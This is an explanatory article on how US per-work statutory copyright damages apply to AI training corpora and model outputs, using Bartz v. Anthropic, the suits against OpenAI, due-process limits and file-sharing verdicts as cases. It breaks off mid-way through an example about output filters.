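# Per-Work Statutory Damages for AI Training Data and Outputs, and the Risk of Copyright Trolling

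## What are per-work statutory damages, and why does US copyright law have them?

Statutory damages are amounts set by law that an injured party can recover without proving a loss. US copyright law sets a range for each work infringed, ordinarily $750 to $30,000, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, meaning knowing or reckless. The legal scholars Samuelson, Hill and Wheatland surveyed 177 countries in 2013 and found statutory damages for copyright in only 24, most of them with developing or emerging economies.

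Statutory damages are awarded per work, and a training corpus, the collection of texts, images, recordings or code used to train an AI model, can hold millions of works. Copyright owners had dozens of suits pending over this copying by May 2025, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). A rule made for a few works may not suit millions. If the awards are too low, a developer can copy first and treat the damages as a cost of business. If they far exceed any loss, they could ruin a developer over copying that did little harm, and could make it profitable to collect copyright claims in bulk just for the settlements.

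### The owner's choice

Under section 504 of the Copyright Act, printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, an owner who proves infringement can recover either actual damages plus the infringer's profits, or statutory damages. For the first option, the owner proves a loss, such as a missed licence fee, and adds whatever the infringer earned from the infringement, without counting the same money twice. To establish profits, the owner has to show only gross revenue; the infringer must then prove its expenses and the share of revenue that came from something other than the work. The owner can switch to statutory damages under section 504(c) at any time before final judgment, and the infringer cannot prevent it.

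The court can award whatever sum it "considers just" between $750 and $30,000, and the statute gives no further guidance. If the owner proves that the infringement was willful, the maximum rises to $150,000, but the minimum stays at $750. If the infringer proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing, the court can reduce the award to as little as $200. Nonprofit schools, libraries and archives owe no statutory damages if they reasonably believed that the law allowed their copying, and public broadcasters are also exempt in some cases. Commercial AI developers do not qualify for these exemptions. These figures were still in force in August 2026, when CustomsMobile, a website that republishes the US Code, last checked its copy.

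Most courts hold an infringer liable however careful it was, and consider its state of mind only when they set the award, as the law article *Infringement Episodes* (2024) explains. Past infringements are evidence of willfulness. So is failing to buy a licence when the defendant usually buys them, which could matter for AI developers that license some of their material. A close legal question weighs against willfulness. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services*, a 1996 case about a copy shop that sold course readers, the court ruled against the shop but would not call its mistaken view of the law willful, because the judges themselves had split on the point. *Mountainous Awards for Molehill Infringements*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, reports that copyright owners claim willfulness in roughly 81% of cases and that courts find it in 2%.

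### Counting works

Suppose a shop copies ten properly registered photographs and prints each one 500 times. It has made 5,000 infringing prints but infringed only ten works.

| | Per work | Ten photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, if the shop proves innocence | $200 | $2,000 |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $7,500 |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| Willful maximum | $150,000 | $1,500,000 |

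The four totals would be the same with one print of each photograph, or 50,000, instead of 500, though a large print run might persuade a court to go higher within the range. The House committee that reported the 1976 Act stated, in a passage reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, that one infringer of one work owes one amount, however many acts of infringement the suit involves. The number of awards increases only with the number of works or the number of infringers who are separately liable.

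Profits, by contrast, rise with the number of prints sold. If the shop clears $2 on each print, the owner can claim $10,000 in profits for 5,000 prints and $100,000 for 50,000. If the shop sells only one print of each of the ten photographs, its profit is $20, but the owner can still elect statutory damages of at least $7,500. The formula therefore favours owners most when an infringer copies many works and makes little money from each.

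Congress chose to award damages per work, rather than per infringement, to hold awards down. Film and radio companies had complained that an award for every infringement would produce absurd totals, and by 1975 they had won the argument. Damages are still counted per violation for a related wrong, the removal of copyright management information (the data that names a work's author, owner or terms of use). The section of the Act that sets the per-work rule also treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. The Association of Research Libraries (ARL, 2008) defended that rule with the example of a magazine that contains 100 photographs. Someone who infringes the magazine once faces at most $150,000 in damages, whereas a proposed change in the law would have allowed $15 million.

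Courts disagree about what counts as one work. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, considers how the owner issued the material, so in *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* it allowed two musicians one award for each album rather than one for each song. Most other appeals courts that have reached the question ask whether each piece has economic value of its own. In a case about pirated videotapes of the television series *Jade Fox*, the First Circuit held that each episode could receive its own award even though the distributor supplied the series to video stores only as a complete set. If the ten photographs had been published in a single book, the owner might get one award in the Second Circuit and ten in the First. Neither test would help a developer argue that its whole corpus is one compilation, since both depend on how the owners made or sold the works, not on how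 the copier assembled them.

Registration rules further reduce, by a lot, the number of works that qualify for statutory damages. Copyright arises automatically when an author writes something down or records it, but the owner of a US work generally cannot sue until the Copyright Office has registered it or refused a proper application. Section 412, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Notice, Deposit, and Registration*, also bars statutory damages and attorney's fees for infringement that began before registration, unless the owner registered within three months of first publication. If the photographer had met the deadline for only four of the ten pictures, the ordinary range would fall to between $3,000 and $120,000, with actual damages and the infringer's profits for the other six. In *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*, a 2024 column in Communications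 of the ACM, Pamela Samuelson expected that most plaintiffs in the AI class actions would not meet this requirement, but thought that *The New York Times*, Concord Music and Getty Images might, because they register their works regularly.

Losing the ability to recover attorney's fees can matter as much as losing the award. Section 505 lets a court order the losing side to pay the winner's reasonable fees. A 2017 survey of intellectual property lawyers, which *Infringement Episodes* cites, put the median cost of a copyright case between $200,000 and $1 million. An owner with $10,000 at stake and no prospect of recovering fees has little reason to sue.

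Either party can have a jury decide statutory damages, including the amount, even though the Act's reference to "the court" suggests a judge. The Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998, reproduced by FindLaw) that the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees jury trials in civil cases, gives them this right. C. Elvin Feltner's television stations had kept broadcasting Columbia's series after Columbia ended their licences. A judge counted each episode on each station as a separate infringement, for a total of 440, and awarded $20,000 for each, or $8.8 million. Feltner won the right to a jury trial on appeal, but for the same broadcasts the jury awarded $72,000 per infringement, more than $31 million in all.

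### From compensation to punishment

The earliest copyright statutes charged infringers by the sheet, a penny under England's Statute of Anne (1710) and fifty cents under the US act of 1790. Half the money went to the government in both countries. Samuelson and Wheatland (2009), in *Statutory Damages in Copyright Law*, regard these sums as penalties rather than early versions of modern statutory damages, because they were unrelated to any actual loss. In 1909 Congress separated punishment from compensation. It made willful infringement for profit a crime, and it let owners who could not easily prove their losses recover between $250 and $5,000. That range left some room for deterrence, but the award, in the words of the Act, "shall not be regarded as a penalty".

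Copyright owners did have difficulty proving what they were owed. At a 1905 conference on the draft law, Edmund Wetmore of the American Bar Association objected that an owner could admit to losing one dollar and still demand at least $500. George Haven Putnam, representing the publishers, replied that the *New York Journal* had reprinted a book without consent and then claimed it had no profits to hand over because its circulation had not grown. *Mountainous Awards for Molehill Infringements* relies heavily on this exchange to argue that the minimum was meant to address the difficulty of proof rather than to deter infringement, since Putnam could otherwise have said that $500 would deter the next newspaper. One exchange at a conference is thin evidence of what Congress wanted, but this reading does fit the wording of the Act.

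In *F. W. Woolworth Co. v. Contemporary Arts, Inc.* (1952), the US Supreme Court added deterrence to the old rationale for statutory damages, which was that losses are hard to prove. Woolworth had bought 127 dozen china cocker spaniels at 60 cents each and sold them at $1.19, without knowing that its supplier had copied them. Its gross profit was $899.16, and the trial judge awarded $5,000. The majority upheld the award, writing that the rule "is designed to discourage wrongful conduct" and that a court could impose liability even for "uninjurious and unprofitable" infringements. Justice Black dissented because he thought the sum seemed punitive and that an owner who could prove the infringer's profits should receive only those.

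The 1976 Act lowered awards by counting them per work, but raised them by setting a higher maximum for willful infringement. According to the committee reports, that maximum was meant for "exceptional cases", but courts have often applied it to people who merely should have known better, as Samuelson and Wheatland complain. Congress has since raised the amounts, which were originally $250 to $10,000 for ordinary infringement.

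In the cases that *Infringement Episodes* collects, judges today seem to cite whichever purpose suits the award before them. A federal court in Kansas held in 2018 that an award may be "wholly punitive", while a California court held in 2021 that it must bear a "plausible relationship" to actual damages. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, described the purposes as both compensatory and punitive in 2009, then warned in 2021 against giving owners a windfall. Some judges multiply the licence fee that the infringer should have paid, for example tripling a $5,000 fee to $15,000, but they have not agreed on the multiplier.

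The text of the Act doesn't settle whether statutory damages are meant to compensate owners. The requirement that an owner choose between statutory and actual damages suggests they are, since it makes sense if one substitutes for the other. Innocent infringers also have to pay, and it is hard to deter someone who had no reason to think they were doing wrong. But Congress did not limit statutory damages to cases where proof is difficult, and awards rise with blame. *Mountainous Awards for Molehill Infringements* answers the last point by arguing that willfulness is indirect evidence of a work's value, because a person who knowingly risks a lawsuit must value the work highly. That might justify somewhat larger awards, but it seems a weak reason for a ceiling five times as high when the owner has lost the same amount.

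The award for a book in a training corpus depends mostly on which purpose the court thinks statutory damages serve. A court that wants to compensate will look for the fee the author could have charged, while one that wants to deter or punish can award many times as much. The maximum for willful infringement is 200 times the ordinary minimum.

### Training, fair use and class actions

A generative AI model produces text, images, sound or code, called outputs, on request. Its developer first gathers a corpus of training material. Most of this comes from the open internet, but some lawsuits accuse developers of taking books from shadow libraries such as Library Genesis (LibGen), which are online collections of books and papers copied without permission. Training then adjusts a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of numerical settings called weights, which start out random.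 Software repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the results and adjusts the weights to reduce it. For a language model, the task is typically to predict the next fragment of text. The U.S. Copyright Office describes the aim as a model that has learned patterns it can apply to new material, rather than one that has memorized its examples. Models still memorize some of them, and a determined user can sometimes get a model to reproduce a work. The Office considers infringement separately for data collection, training and outputs. But a developer that copies a novel once to collect it and again to train on it owes only one statutory award for that novel if one suit covers both acts.

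Whether a developer owes anything may depend on fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. For AI training, the U.S. Copyright Office considers, among other things, whether the use is transformative and commercial, whether the developer got the works unlawfully, and whether owners lose sales or licence fees. If the defence succeeds, there is no infringement and the developer owes nothing. If it fails, the statutory damages range applies to every timely registered work in the suit. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called fair use "the right to hire a lawyer" because a defendant learns whether the use was fair only afterwards, from a court.

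Few authors could pay for such a case over one book. In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim. A judge must first agree that the claims are similar enough to try together, and the outcome then binds every member who has not opted out. Samuelson noted in Communications of the ACM that the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, limited its proposed class against OpenAI to authors who had registered in time, so that every member could claim statutory damages. Such a class brings in thousands of owners who would never have sued by themselves, each claiming at least $750 per work. Samuelson and Wheatland had warned in 2009 that class actions and suits against technology developers were especially likely to produce statutory awards that were "grossly excessive" compared with the actual loss.

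## How large do the totals become for a training corpus, and can courts reduce them?

Statutory damages come from one multiplication:

total = number of eligible works × award per work

A work is eligible for statutory damages if the defendant infringed it and the owner registered it early enough. The jury then sets an award per work within the statutory range. That choice largely determines the total in a suit over ten photographs, but the number of works matters just as much in a suit over a training corpus. Even a lenient jury ordinarily has to award at least $750 per work, which comes to $750 million for a million works.

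### From seven million files to 482,460 works

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action that settled for $1.5 billion, produced an unusually detailed count. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, downloaded about five million files from LibGen in 2021. In 2022 it took about two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), a copy of another shadow library, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025). If every file had been an eligible work, the maximum statutory damages would have been $1.05 trillion. The final list had 482,460 works, about 7% of the number of files.

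Both libraries came with catalogues that listed each file's title, author, publisher, ISBN (the number that identifies a published edition) and hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. The same file always produces the same hash, so anyone can check whether a file on Anthropic's disks is the one listed in the catalogue. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*, the plaintiffs' lawyers compared the files with Copyright Office records and ISBN databases and checked many of them by hand. They identified each work by its copyright registration number, which kept them from counting the same registration twice.

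Duplicates made up the largest group of discarded files. The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live*, a news item for romance writers that relays the settlement website's explanation, puts them at roughly three million. That figure is second-hand and rounded, but plausible. Anthropic's engineers had tried to avoid overlap by comparing the two catalogues and taking from PiLiMi only what LibGen lacked, but they still ended up with several copies of many books. The LibGen download included two copies of Charles Graeber's *The Good Nurse*. Kirk Wallace Johnson's *The Feather Thief* was in LibGen once and in PiLiMi twice, and all three files count as one work.

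By the same account, another 2.5 million files were in languages other than English, and most of those works had no US registration. That left about 1.5 million works in English. If nearly all the works on the final list are in English, roughly a third of those 1.5 million passed the remaining tests.

One test was whether the book had an ISBN or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent product number. The Copyright Act requires neither, but the court required one so that the lawyers could connect each file to a registration. This requirement excluded books from before 1970, when ISBNs began, unless a later edition had a number. It also excluded most short works. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) gives the example of a story in an anthology. The publisher's registration usually covers only the selection and arrangement of the stories, so the author of one story would have needed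 a separate registration and ISBN, and short stories almost never have their own ISBN. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?*, a post on a site that warns authors about bad deals, calls the requirement unfair for this reason.

The other tests concerned registration. Many authors had never registered at all. Those who had needed to meet two deadlines:

- They had to register before Anthropic downloaded the book, or within three months of publication. This is the section 412 deadline for statutory damages.
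- They had to register within five years of publication. The Act treats such a registration as presumptive proof that the copyright is valid, which spared the lawyers from proving it separately for each book.

A book published in January 2020 and registered by its author in December 2021 qualifies if Anthropic got it only from PiLiMi in July 2022, but not if Anthropic got it from LibGen in June 2021, because the registration then came too late. Nothing published or registered after July 2022 could qualify, as the Association of American Publishers told its members.

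The class contains 482,460 works, but somewhat more could have qualified for statutory damages. An author who registered a work six years after publication but before the download missed the class deadline and still met section 412. That author can sue individually because the settlement released only claims over works on the list.

The judge also refused to certify a class for Books3, an earlier collection of 196,640 files that Anthropic had downloaded. Books3 had no catalogue, its file names were sometimes only a private label such as "math", and the plaintiffs had not shown a reliable way to match the files to registrations. Anthropic's exposure to a class action therefore depended partly on how well the pirated books were catalogued.

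### What the counts come to

The count is much larger in a New York suit against OpenAI. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* and other publishers assert 10.8 million works in the suit, which still awaits a ruling on fair use.

| Award per work | 482,460 works (Anthropic, final list) | 7 million works (Anthropic, if every file had qualified) | 10.8 million works (asserted against OpenAI) |
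|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (innocent minimum) | $96.5 million | $1.4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $361.8 million | $5.25 billion | $8.1 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion | $210 billion | $324 billion |
| $150,000 (willful maximum) | $72.4 billion | $1.05 trillion | $1.62 trillion |

The publishers' count of 10.8 million works is one side's claim and could shrink as Anthropic's seven million did. It may shrink less, because publishers choose which works to assert, whereas the seven million was everything Anthropic had downloaded. If a tenth of the works remain in the case, the minimum statutory damages would be $810 million.

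Lawyers argue from these totals even though nobody expects a court to award $1 trillion. Anthropic itself multiplied $150,000 by five million books, which makes $750 billion, when it asked the judge not to certify the class. Years earlier, Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, complained at a public meeting that "aggregating $150,000 across hundreds and thousands produces obscene numbers", according to Managing IP's *Copyright*.

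### Why winning on training adds nothing

The Act allows only one award per work in a suit, so the class certification order limited owners to one recovery for a book that Anthropic had taken from both LibGen and PiLiMi.

*With statutory damages, the Shadow Library Strategy offers the same potential amount*, a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, extends the point to training. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, but that downloading them from shadow libraries to build a permanent collection was not. If the authors had also won on training, statutory damages would still have been between $750 and $150,000 per book, so the potential total would not have changed.

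The post relies on *Walt Disney Co. v. Powell*, a 1990 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Carl Powell sold souvenir shirts with pictures of Mickey and Minnie Mouse, and the trial judge made six awards because Disney held six copyrights in the mice in various poses. The appeals court found only two works, Mickey and Minnie, so it allowed at most two awards.

The argument works only for books that a developer acquired unlawfully. Anthropic also bought and scanned printed books, and Judge Alsup held that scanning them and training on them were both fair use. If he had ruled against training, the owners of those books could have recovered at least $750 per book instead of nothing. The ruling on training determines whether a developer that buys everything it trains on owes anything.

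A training win could also affect how much the jury awards within the range. The blog speculates that evidence about training would make jurors more lenient because it explains why the company wanted the books, while evidence about a shadow library alone "probably would sound bad". But jurors could equally decide that building a valuable product from pirated books made the piracy worse.

The one-award limit also applies to each suit separately. The settlement released no claims over outputs, so an author whose book Claude reproduced could in principle seek another award for the same book in a new suit.

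An author can't easily avoid the limit by claiming actual damages instead of statutory damages. The author could claim the fee for a training licence, which the blog puts at close to $3,000 a book in a market that has barely begun. The author could also claim a share of the developer's profits, but in the Ninth Circuit would have to show that infringing this book helped to produce the revenue, which is very hard for one book among millions.

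### Articles, albums and photographs

Books are comparatively easy to count because most are published one at a time. Other works are published in bundles, and courts differ on how to count them. Most of the large AI suits are in either California, where courts ask whether each piece has economic value of its own, or New York, where courts ask whether the owner issued each piece separately or as part of the bundle.

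Suppose a developer trains a music model on an album of twelve songs. In California, the label can probably claim twelve awards, or at least $9,000. In New York, it gets one award, or at least $750, if it sold the songs only as an album. But the Second Circuit held in *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016) that songs on an album can earn separate awards if the label also sold them individually. A label that sold every track as a download therefore has twelve works in either court, even if it made that choice years before anyone trained a music model.

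The Copyright Office lets a photographer register up to 750 published photographs in one application and treats each as a separate work. If all 750 end up in a training corpus, a photographer who registered them in time can claim at least $562,500 in statutory damages, while one who never registered them can claim none.

The way works are registered doesn't always determine the number of awards. In *Sullivan v. Flora* (2019), an artist had registered 33 illustrations as two collections, and the trial court allowed 33 awards. On appeal, the Seventh Circuit sent the case back because nobody had determined whether each illustration had value by itself.

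The difference could be greatest for news. A newspaper can register a month of issues in one application, and the Copyright Office registers each issue as a collective work, a bundle of separate contributions. But online, each article has its own address, and readers usually arrive at one article at a time. The publishers suing OpenAI want damages per article, according to Rijo. A newspaper that runs 200 articles a day publishes 73,000 articles a year in 365 issues. At the minimum award, a year's damages would be $54.75 million if counted by article or $273,750 if counted by issue.

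The economic value test seems likely to favour the publishers, since a news article can attract readers by itself. But their suit is in New York, where the court must decide whether the newspaper issued its articles separately, as a bundle, or both. The *MP3tunes* decision helps the publishers if online publication counts as issuing each article individually.

*Mountainous Awards for Molehill Infringements* objects that the economic value test defeats one purpose of statutory damages, which is to spare both sides an expensive inquiry into what each work is worth. The objection is stronger for a corpus than for an album, because no court could hear experts on the separate value of 10.8 million articles. The court would need a rule for whole categories of work.

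None of these rules measures harm. Two novelists may sell the same number of copies and lose the same licence fee, but only the one who registered in time can ask for $150,000. The defence of the registration rule is that it rewards owners for putting their claims on a public record where a would-be licensee can find them, but this defence is weaker when the copier takes millions of books without looking any of them up.

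### What juries and judges can take off

Once the court has counted the works, the jury can still choose any amount per work within the statutory range. In *Bartz*, the jury would first have decided whether Anthropic acted willfully, then weighed factors such as the authors' actual loss and the need for deterrence. Anthropic wanted credit for later buying printed copies of many of the books it had pirated. The judge thought a jury could consider this for groups of books rather than one by one.

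Juries and judges often choose the bottom of the range. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) cites a study by Benjamin Brady, Roy Germano and Christopher Sprigman, which found that $750 is the most common award among cases that owners win on the merits. The Authors Guild told members who wondered why the plaintiffs had settled for about $3,000 a book that courts rarely award the maximum, especially when there are many works. A realistic forecast of Anthropic's damages would therefore have been well below $72.4 billion, though most of the cases in the study presumably involved far fewer works and less deliberate copying.

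A jury can go below $750 only if it finds that the infringer was innocent, which lowers the minimum to $200. The same opinion left open the possibility that Anthropic could show it reasonably believed its copying was fair use. But according to *Mountainous Awards for Molehill Infringements*, courts define innocence so narrowly that the lower minimum hardly matters in practice. A developer that copied public web pages on its lawyers' advice might have some chance of qualifying, but one that used a shadow library after the FBI had shut down the original would probably have very little.

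If the jury awards too much, the judge can order a remittitur. The judge determines the largest sum a reasonable jury could have awarded on the evidence, and the copyright owner must accept that sum or go through a new trial. The suit against Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who shared 24 songs over the file-sharing service KaZaA, is one example. The record companies first offered to settle for $5,000. She refused, and the case went through three juries.

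| Year | Decision | Per song | Total for 24 songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | First jury | $9,250 | $222,000 |
| 2009 | Second jury | $80,000 | $1,920,000 |
| 2010 | Judge's remittitur | $2,250 | $54,000 |
| 2010 | Third jury | $62,500 | $1,500,000 |
| 2011 | Judge's reduction on constitutional grounds | $2,250 | $54,000 |
| 2012 | Appeals court | $9,250 | $222,000 |

Judge Michael Davis threw out the first verdict because he had misinstructed the jury. He cut the second award to three times the statutory minimum, the most he considered justifiable against someone who had made no money from the songs. The companies rejected the reduced sum, and a third jury again awarded far more.

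Judge Davis was troubled by the verdicts but never reduced an award below the minimum of $750 per work. A remittitur lowers an award to the most that a reasonable jury could give, and a jury can't legally give less than the minimum. For the 482,460 books, a remittitur therefore couldn't reduce the total below $361.8 million unless the defendant proved that its infringement was innocent.

### The constitutional limit

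Due process, the constitutional guarantee against arbitrary punishment and loss of property, can override a statute. The leading case on statutory damages is *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Co. v. Williams* (1919). Arkansas had capped railway fares and let an overcharged passenger recover between $50 and $300. The railway overcharged two sisters by 66 cents each, and each won $75, about 114 times her loss.

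The US Supreme Court upheld the awards. It held that a penalty violates due process only if it is "so severe and oppressive as to be wholly disproportioned to the offense" and "obviously unreasonable". The Court refused to test the $75 penalty against the 66-cent overcharge, because a legislature can base a penalty on the wrong done to the public. It also considered how many chances railways have to overcharge people and the importance of keeping them to the official fares. A copyright owner suing an AI developer could make similar arguments about how easy it is to copy books and the need to protect the market for licences.

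Davis relied on *Williams* when he cut the third verdict to $54,000, but the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota, disagreed with the result. By then the companies were asking only for the first jury's $222,000, and the court held that amount constitutional. The songs would have cost $23.76 to buy, according to Managing IP, so the award was more than 9,000 times the purchase price.

That ratio overstates the excess, because the companies complained that she had offered the songs to other people, and nobody could say how many had copied them. Steven Tepp, a consultant who spoke at the same meeting as Menell, argued that one person sharing songs might do as much harm as a business. A traditional reason for statutory damages is that such harm is hard to measure.

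*Sony BMG v. Tenenbaum* ended the same way. A jury ordered Joel Tenenbaum, a student in Boston, to pay $22,500 for each of 30 songs, or $675,000. Judge Nancy Gertner cut this to $67,500 on constitutional grounds in 2010, using the same $2,250 per song as Davis. The First Circuit reversed her in 2011, holding that she should have considered a remittitur before turning to the Constitution. After another judge refused to reduce the verdict, the First Circuit upheld the full $675,000 in 2013, noting that it was only 15% of the maximum for willful infringement.

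Both defendants wanted the appeals courts to use the stricter test for punitive damages, which juries award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Under *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), courts compare punitive damages with the actual harm, among other things, and are suspicious of a high ratio. Samuelson and Wheatland had argued in 2009 that the same principles should limit copyright awards.

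Both appeals courts refused to apply the *Gore* test. One reason for the test is that a defendant should have fair warning of what its conduct may cost, and the Copyright Act gives that warning by stating the range of damages per work. That is a good answer for a single song. An AI developer also knows the range and roughly how many works it is copying, but it may have no idea how many are registered, so it may be unable to predict the total.

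Neither decision involved anything like a training corpus, but the Eighth Circuit did consider what would happen with more works. Thomas-Rasset had pointed out that 1,000 songs at $9,250 each would come to more than $9 million. The court replied that due process depends on the total award as well as the amount per song, and that a jury facing 1,000 songs might well choose a lower award for each. It did not rule on larger verdicts.

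### Can the total go below the minimum?

Courts have faced much larger totals under other statutes, mostly in class actions. In *Parker v. Time Warner Entertainment* (2003), a privacy suit on behalf of some 12 million cable subscribers, minimum damages of $1,000 per subscriber would have totaled $12 billion. The Second Circuit suggested that due process might allow a court to reduce the total after a verdict, but there was no verdict yet and it did not decide the question.

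In *Golan v. FreeEats.com* (2019), the Eighth Circuit applied *Williams* and upheld a reduction of damages to one-fiftieth of the minimum Congress had set. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act sets a minimum of $500 for each unlawful call, and the defendants had made about 3.2 million automated calls to promote a film, so the minimum total was $1.6 billion. The trial judge instead awarded $10 per call, or about $32 million.

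*Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022) matters more for AI developers because it comes from the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal courts in California. ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products, had made about 1.85 million unlawful automated calls and owed $925 million at $500 per call. The court accepted that $500 for one call is constitutional, but held that the total of such awards can still be so extreme that it violates due process.

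The appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the *Williams* test to the total. The factors included the award to each plaintiff, the total, how persistent and blameworthy the conduct was, awards in similar cases, and whether the violations were substantive or technical. Because the $925 million consisted entirely of minimum awards, any reduction would have brought the amount per violation below the statutory minimum.

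Nothing in these decisions limits them to telephone calls, so a copyright defendant in California can argue for less than $750 per work. But the minimum for all 482,460 books in the Anthropic case was $361.8 million. Anthropic settled for more than four times that, so it would be hard to persuade a judge that the smaller sum was oppressive.

Much would also depend on how the court measures the loss. If an author lost a $3,000 training licence, the $750 minimum is less than the loss, and the court has no excess to reduce. If the author lost only the sale of one $15 book, $750 is 50 times the loss, which is still a lower ratio than the one in *Williams*. A news article might have been worth only a few dollars or cents as training data, so the ratio could be in the hundreds or thousands, and the minimum for 10.8 million articles is $8.1 billion. OpenAI would probably have a stronger argument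 than Anthropic did that the damages are disproportionate.

A developer that knowingly used a pirate library also has a weaker case for a reduction under the *ViSalus* factors than one that copied public web pages while judges disagreed about fair use. But any developer seeking a reduction faces the problem that Congress chose the $750 minimum, and judges are reluctant to replace a number in a statute with one of their own. The Ninth Circuit described such reductions as being for extreme cases. It gave no formula for the new number, and *Golan* offers little guidance, since nothing about the calls made $10 the right figure rather than $5 or $50.

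A developer can't find out early in the case whether a court will reduce the damages. When Anthropic opposed class certification, it warned of "ruinous statutory damages." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that Ninth Circuit precedent forbids judges to deny certification because of enormous potential liability. Courts consider whether an award violates due process only after the jury has set it, and a defendant that appeals must normally post a bond for the judgment during the appeal.

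Copyright owners face the same uncertainty. Some authors objected that the $1.5 billion settlement was too small given what the statute allows. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) responds by quoting a warning from an earlier privacy case against Facebook that "a multi-billion dollar verdict could create its own major risk for the ...". An author who held out for $30,000 a book might have won it from a jury and then lost most of it on appeal several years later.

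## What does the formula produce when a model's outputs copy a work?

A developer whose training is ruled fair use can still owe damages for what its model produces. In 2025, two California judges ruled in *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training on books was fair use. *Beyond Infringement*, a note in the *Stanford Law Review* (Bersh, 2026), points out that neither ruling covered outputs that copy the books.

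For outputs, the formula counts how many different works the model has reproduced, not how many people receive the copies. An owner who wins on both training and outputs in the same suit gets no additional award for the outputs. Output claims therefore matter most to owners whose training claims fail.

### When an output infringes

The copyright owner has to show that the output copied the work, rather than resembling it by chance, and that it copied a substantial amount of the expression that copyright protects.

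Direct evidence of copying is rare, according to Bersh, so owners usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the output is similar to it. Access is easy to prove if the work is in the training corpus, so owners want to see the corpus even when they sue over outputs. A resemblance so close that only copying could explain it may be enough to prove copying without evidence of access.

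Courts in the Ninth Circuit decide whether an output copies enough of a work to infringe by first setting aside unprotected elements, such as facts and ideas, and comparing the rest. They then consider the two works' overall impression. A chatbot that states a novel's premise in one sentence has probably copied nothing protected, but if it prints a whole chapter, it almost certainly has, and the defendant will need a defence such as fair use. A developer that tried to stop its model from reciting songs can still be liable, though its efforts may lower the award.

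An image can infringe without matching any picture in the training data, because copyright also protects distinctive characters. Three film studios rely on this in *Disney v. MiniMax*, their suit against the companies behind the video generator Hailuo AI. In May 2026 a federal judge in California accepted that the complaint identified dozens of characters distinctive enough to be protected, as Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains. If courts count by character, as they did for Mickey and Minnie Mouse on souvenir shirts, a thousand different pictures of one character will yield one award.

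### Evidence that models copy

Samuelson wrote in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 and Claude rarely produced exact or even close copies of their training material. *The New York Times* nevertheless attached more than 100 pages of examples of such copies to its complaint against OpenAI, and the *Daily News* attached dozens of examples to its own. Judge Sidney Stein, who handles the New York suits against OpenAI, cited both collections in April 2025 when he let much of the litigation go ahead, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025).

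In the MiniMax case, the studios' lawyers typed their own prompts into Hailuo AI and got "near perfect likenesses" of their characters, often with costumes and backgrounds the prompts had not mentioned. The judge found it plausible that the system readily produces infringing images. Programmers suing over GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests computer code, found nearly verbatim copies of their own code in its output. GitHub's own research, which Bersh cites, describes Copilot filling an empty file with a standard software licence that had appeared more than 700,000 times in training. Models are more likely to memorize text that appears often in their training data, so famous songs and characters are probably at greater risk of being copied than obscure ones.

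These examples show that models can copy, but not how often they do, because plaintiffs choose which outputs to file. In another suit by Disney, Midjourney, which runs an image generator, asked for the studios' unsuccessful prompts as well as the successful ones. In June 2026 the court refused to order Disney to disclose prompts that had not generated material in the complaint, according to the law blog post *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026). An output that took 500 attempts can therefore look the same in a complaint as one that took a single attempt. An output from a lawyer's prompt also doesn't prove that any ordinary user received the same picture.

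The number of statutory awards hardly depends on how often a model copies, because an owner needs only one infringing output for each work. The rate of copying matters much more for actual damages and for claims that count every violation.

### One song or ten thousand

Suppose copyright owners registered all their songs in time, and a court holds that an AI company itself infringes when its model recites one. One company's model recites the same song to a million users, while another's recites 10,000 songs, each to a single user.

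The first company owes between $750 and $150,000, which is at most 15 cents per copy. The second made a hundredth as many copies but owes between $7.5 million and $1.5 billion, or at least $750 per copy.

The owner of the one song can claim actual damages instead of the $150,000 in statutory damages. If each of the million copies cost it a dollar in lost licence fees, it can claim $1 million.

Counting by work affects what kind of filter a company has reason to build. Say that a model without a filter would recite each of 10,000 songs 100 times, for a million copies in all, and compare two filters that each stop 99% of them:

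- One filter catches 99% of copies at random. The chance that it catches all 100 copies of a particular song is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Roughly 6,300 songs still get through at least once, so minimum damages fall only from $7.5 million to about $4.8 million.
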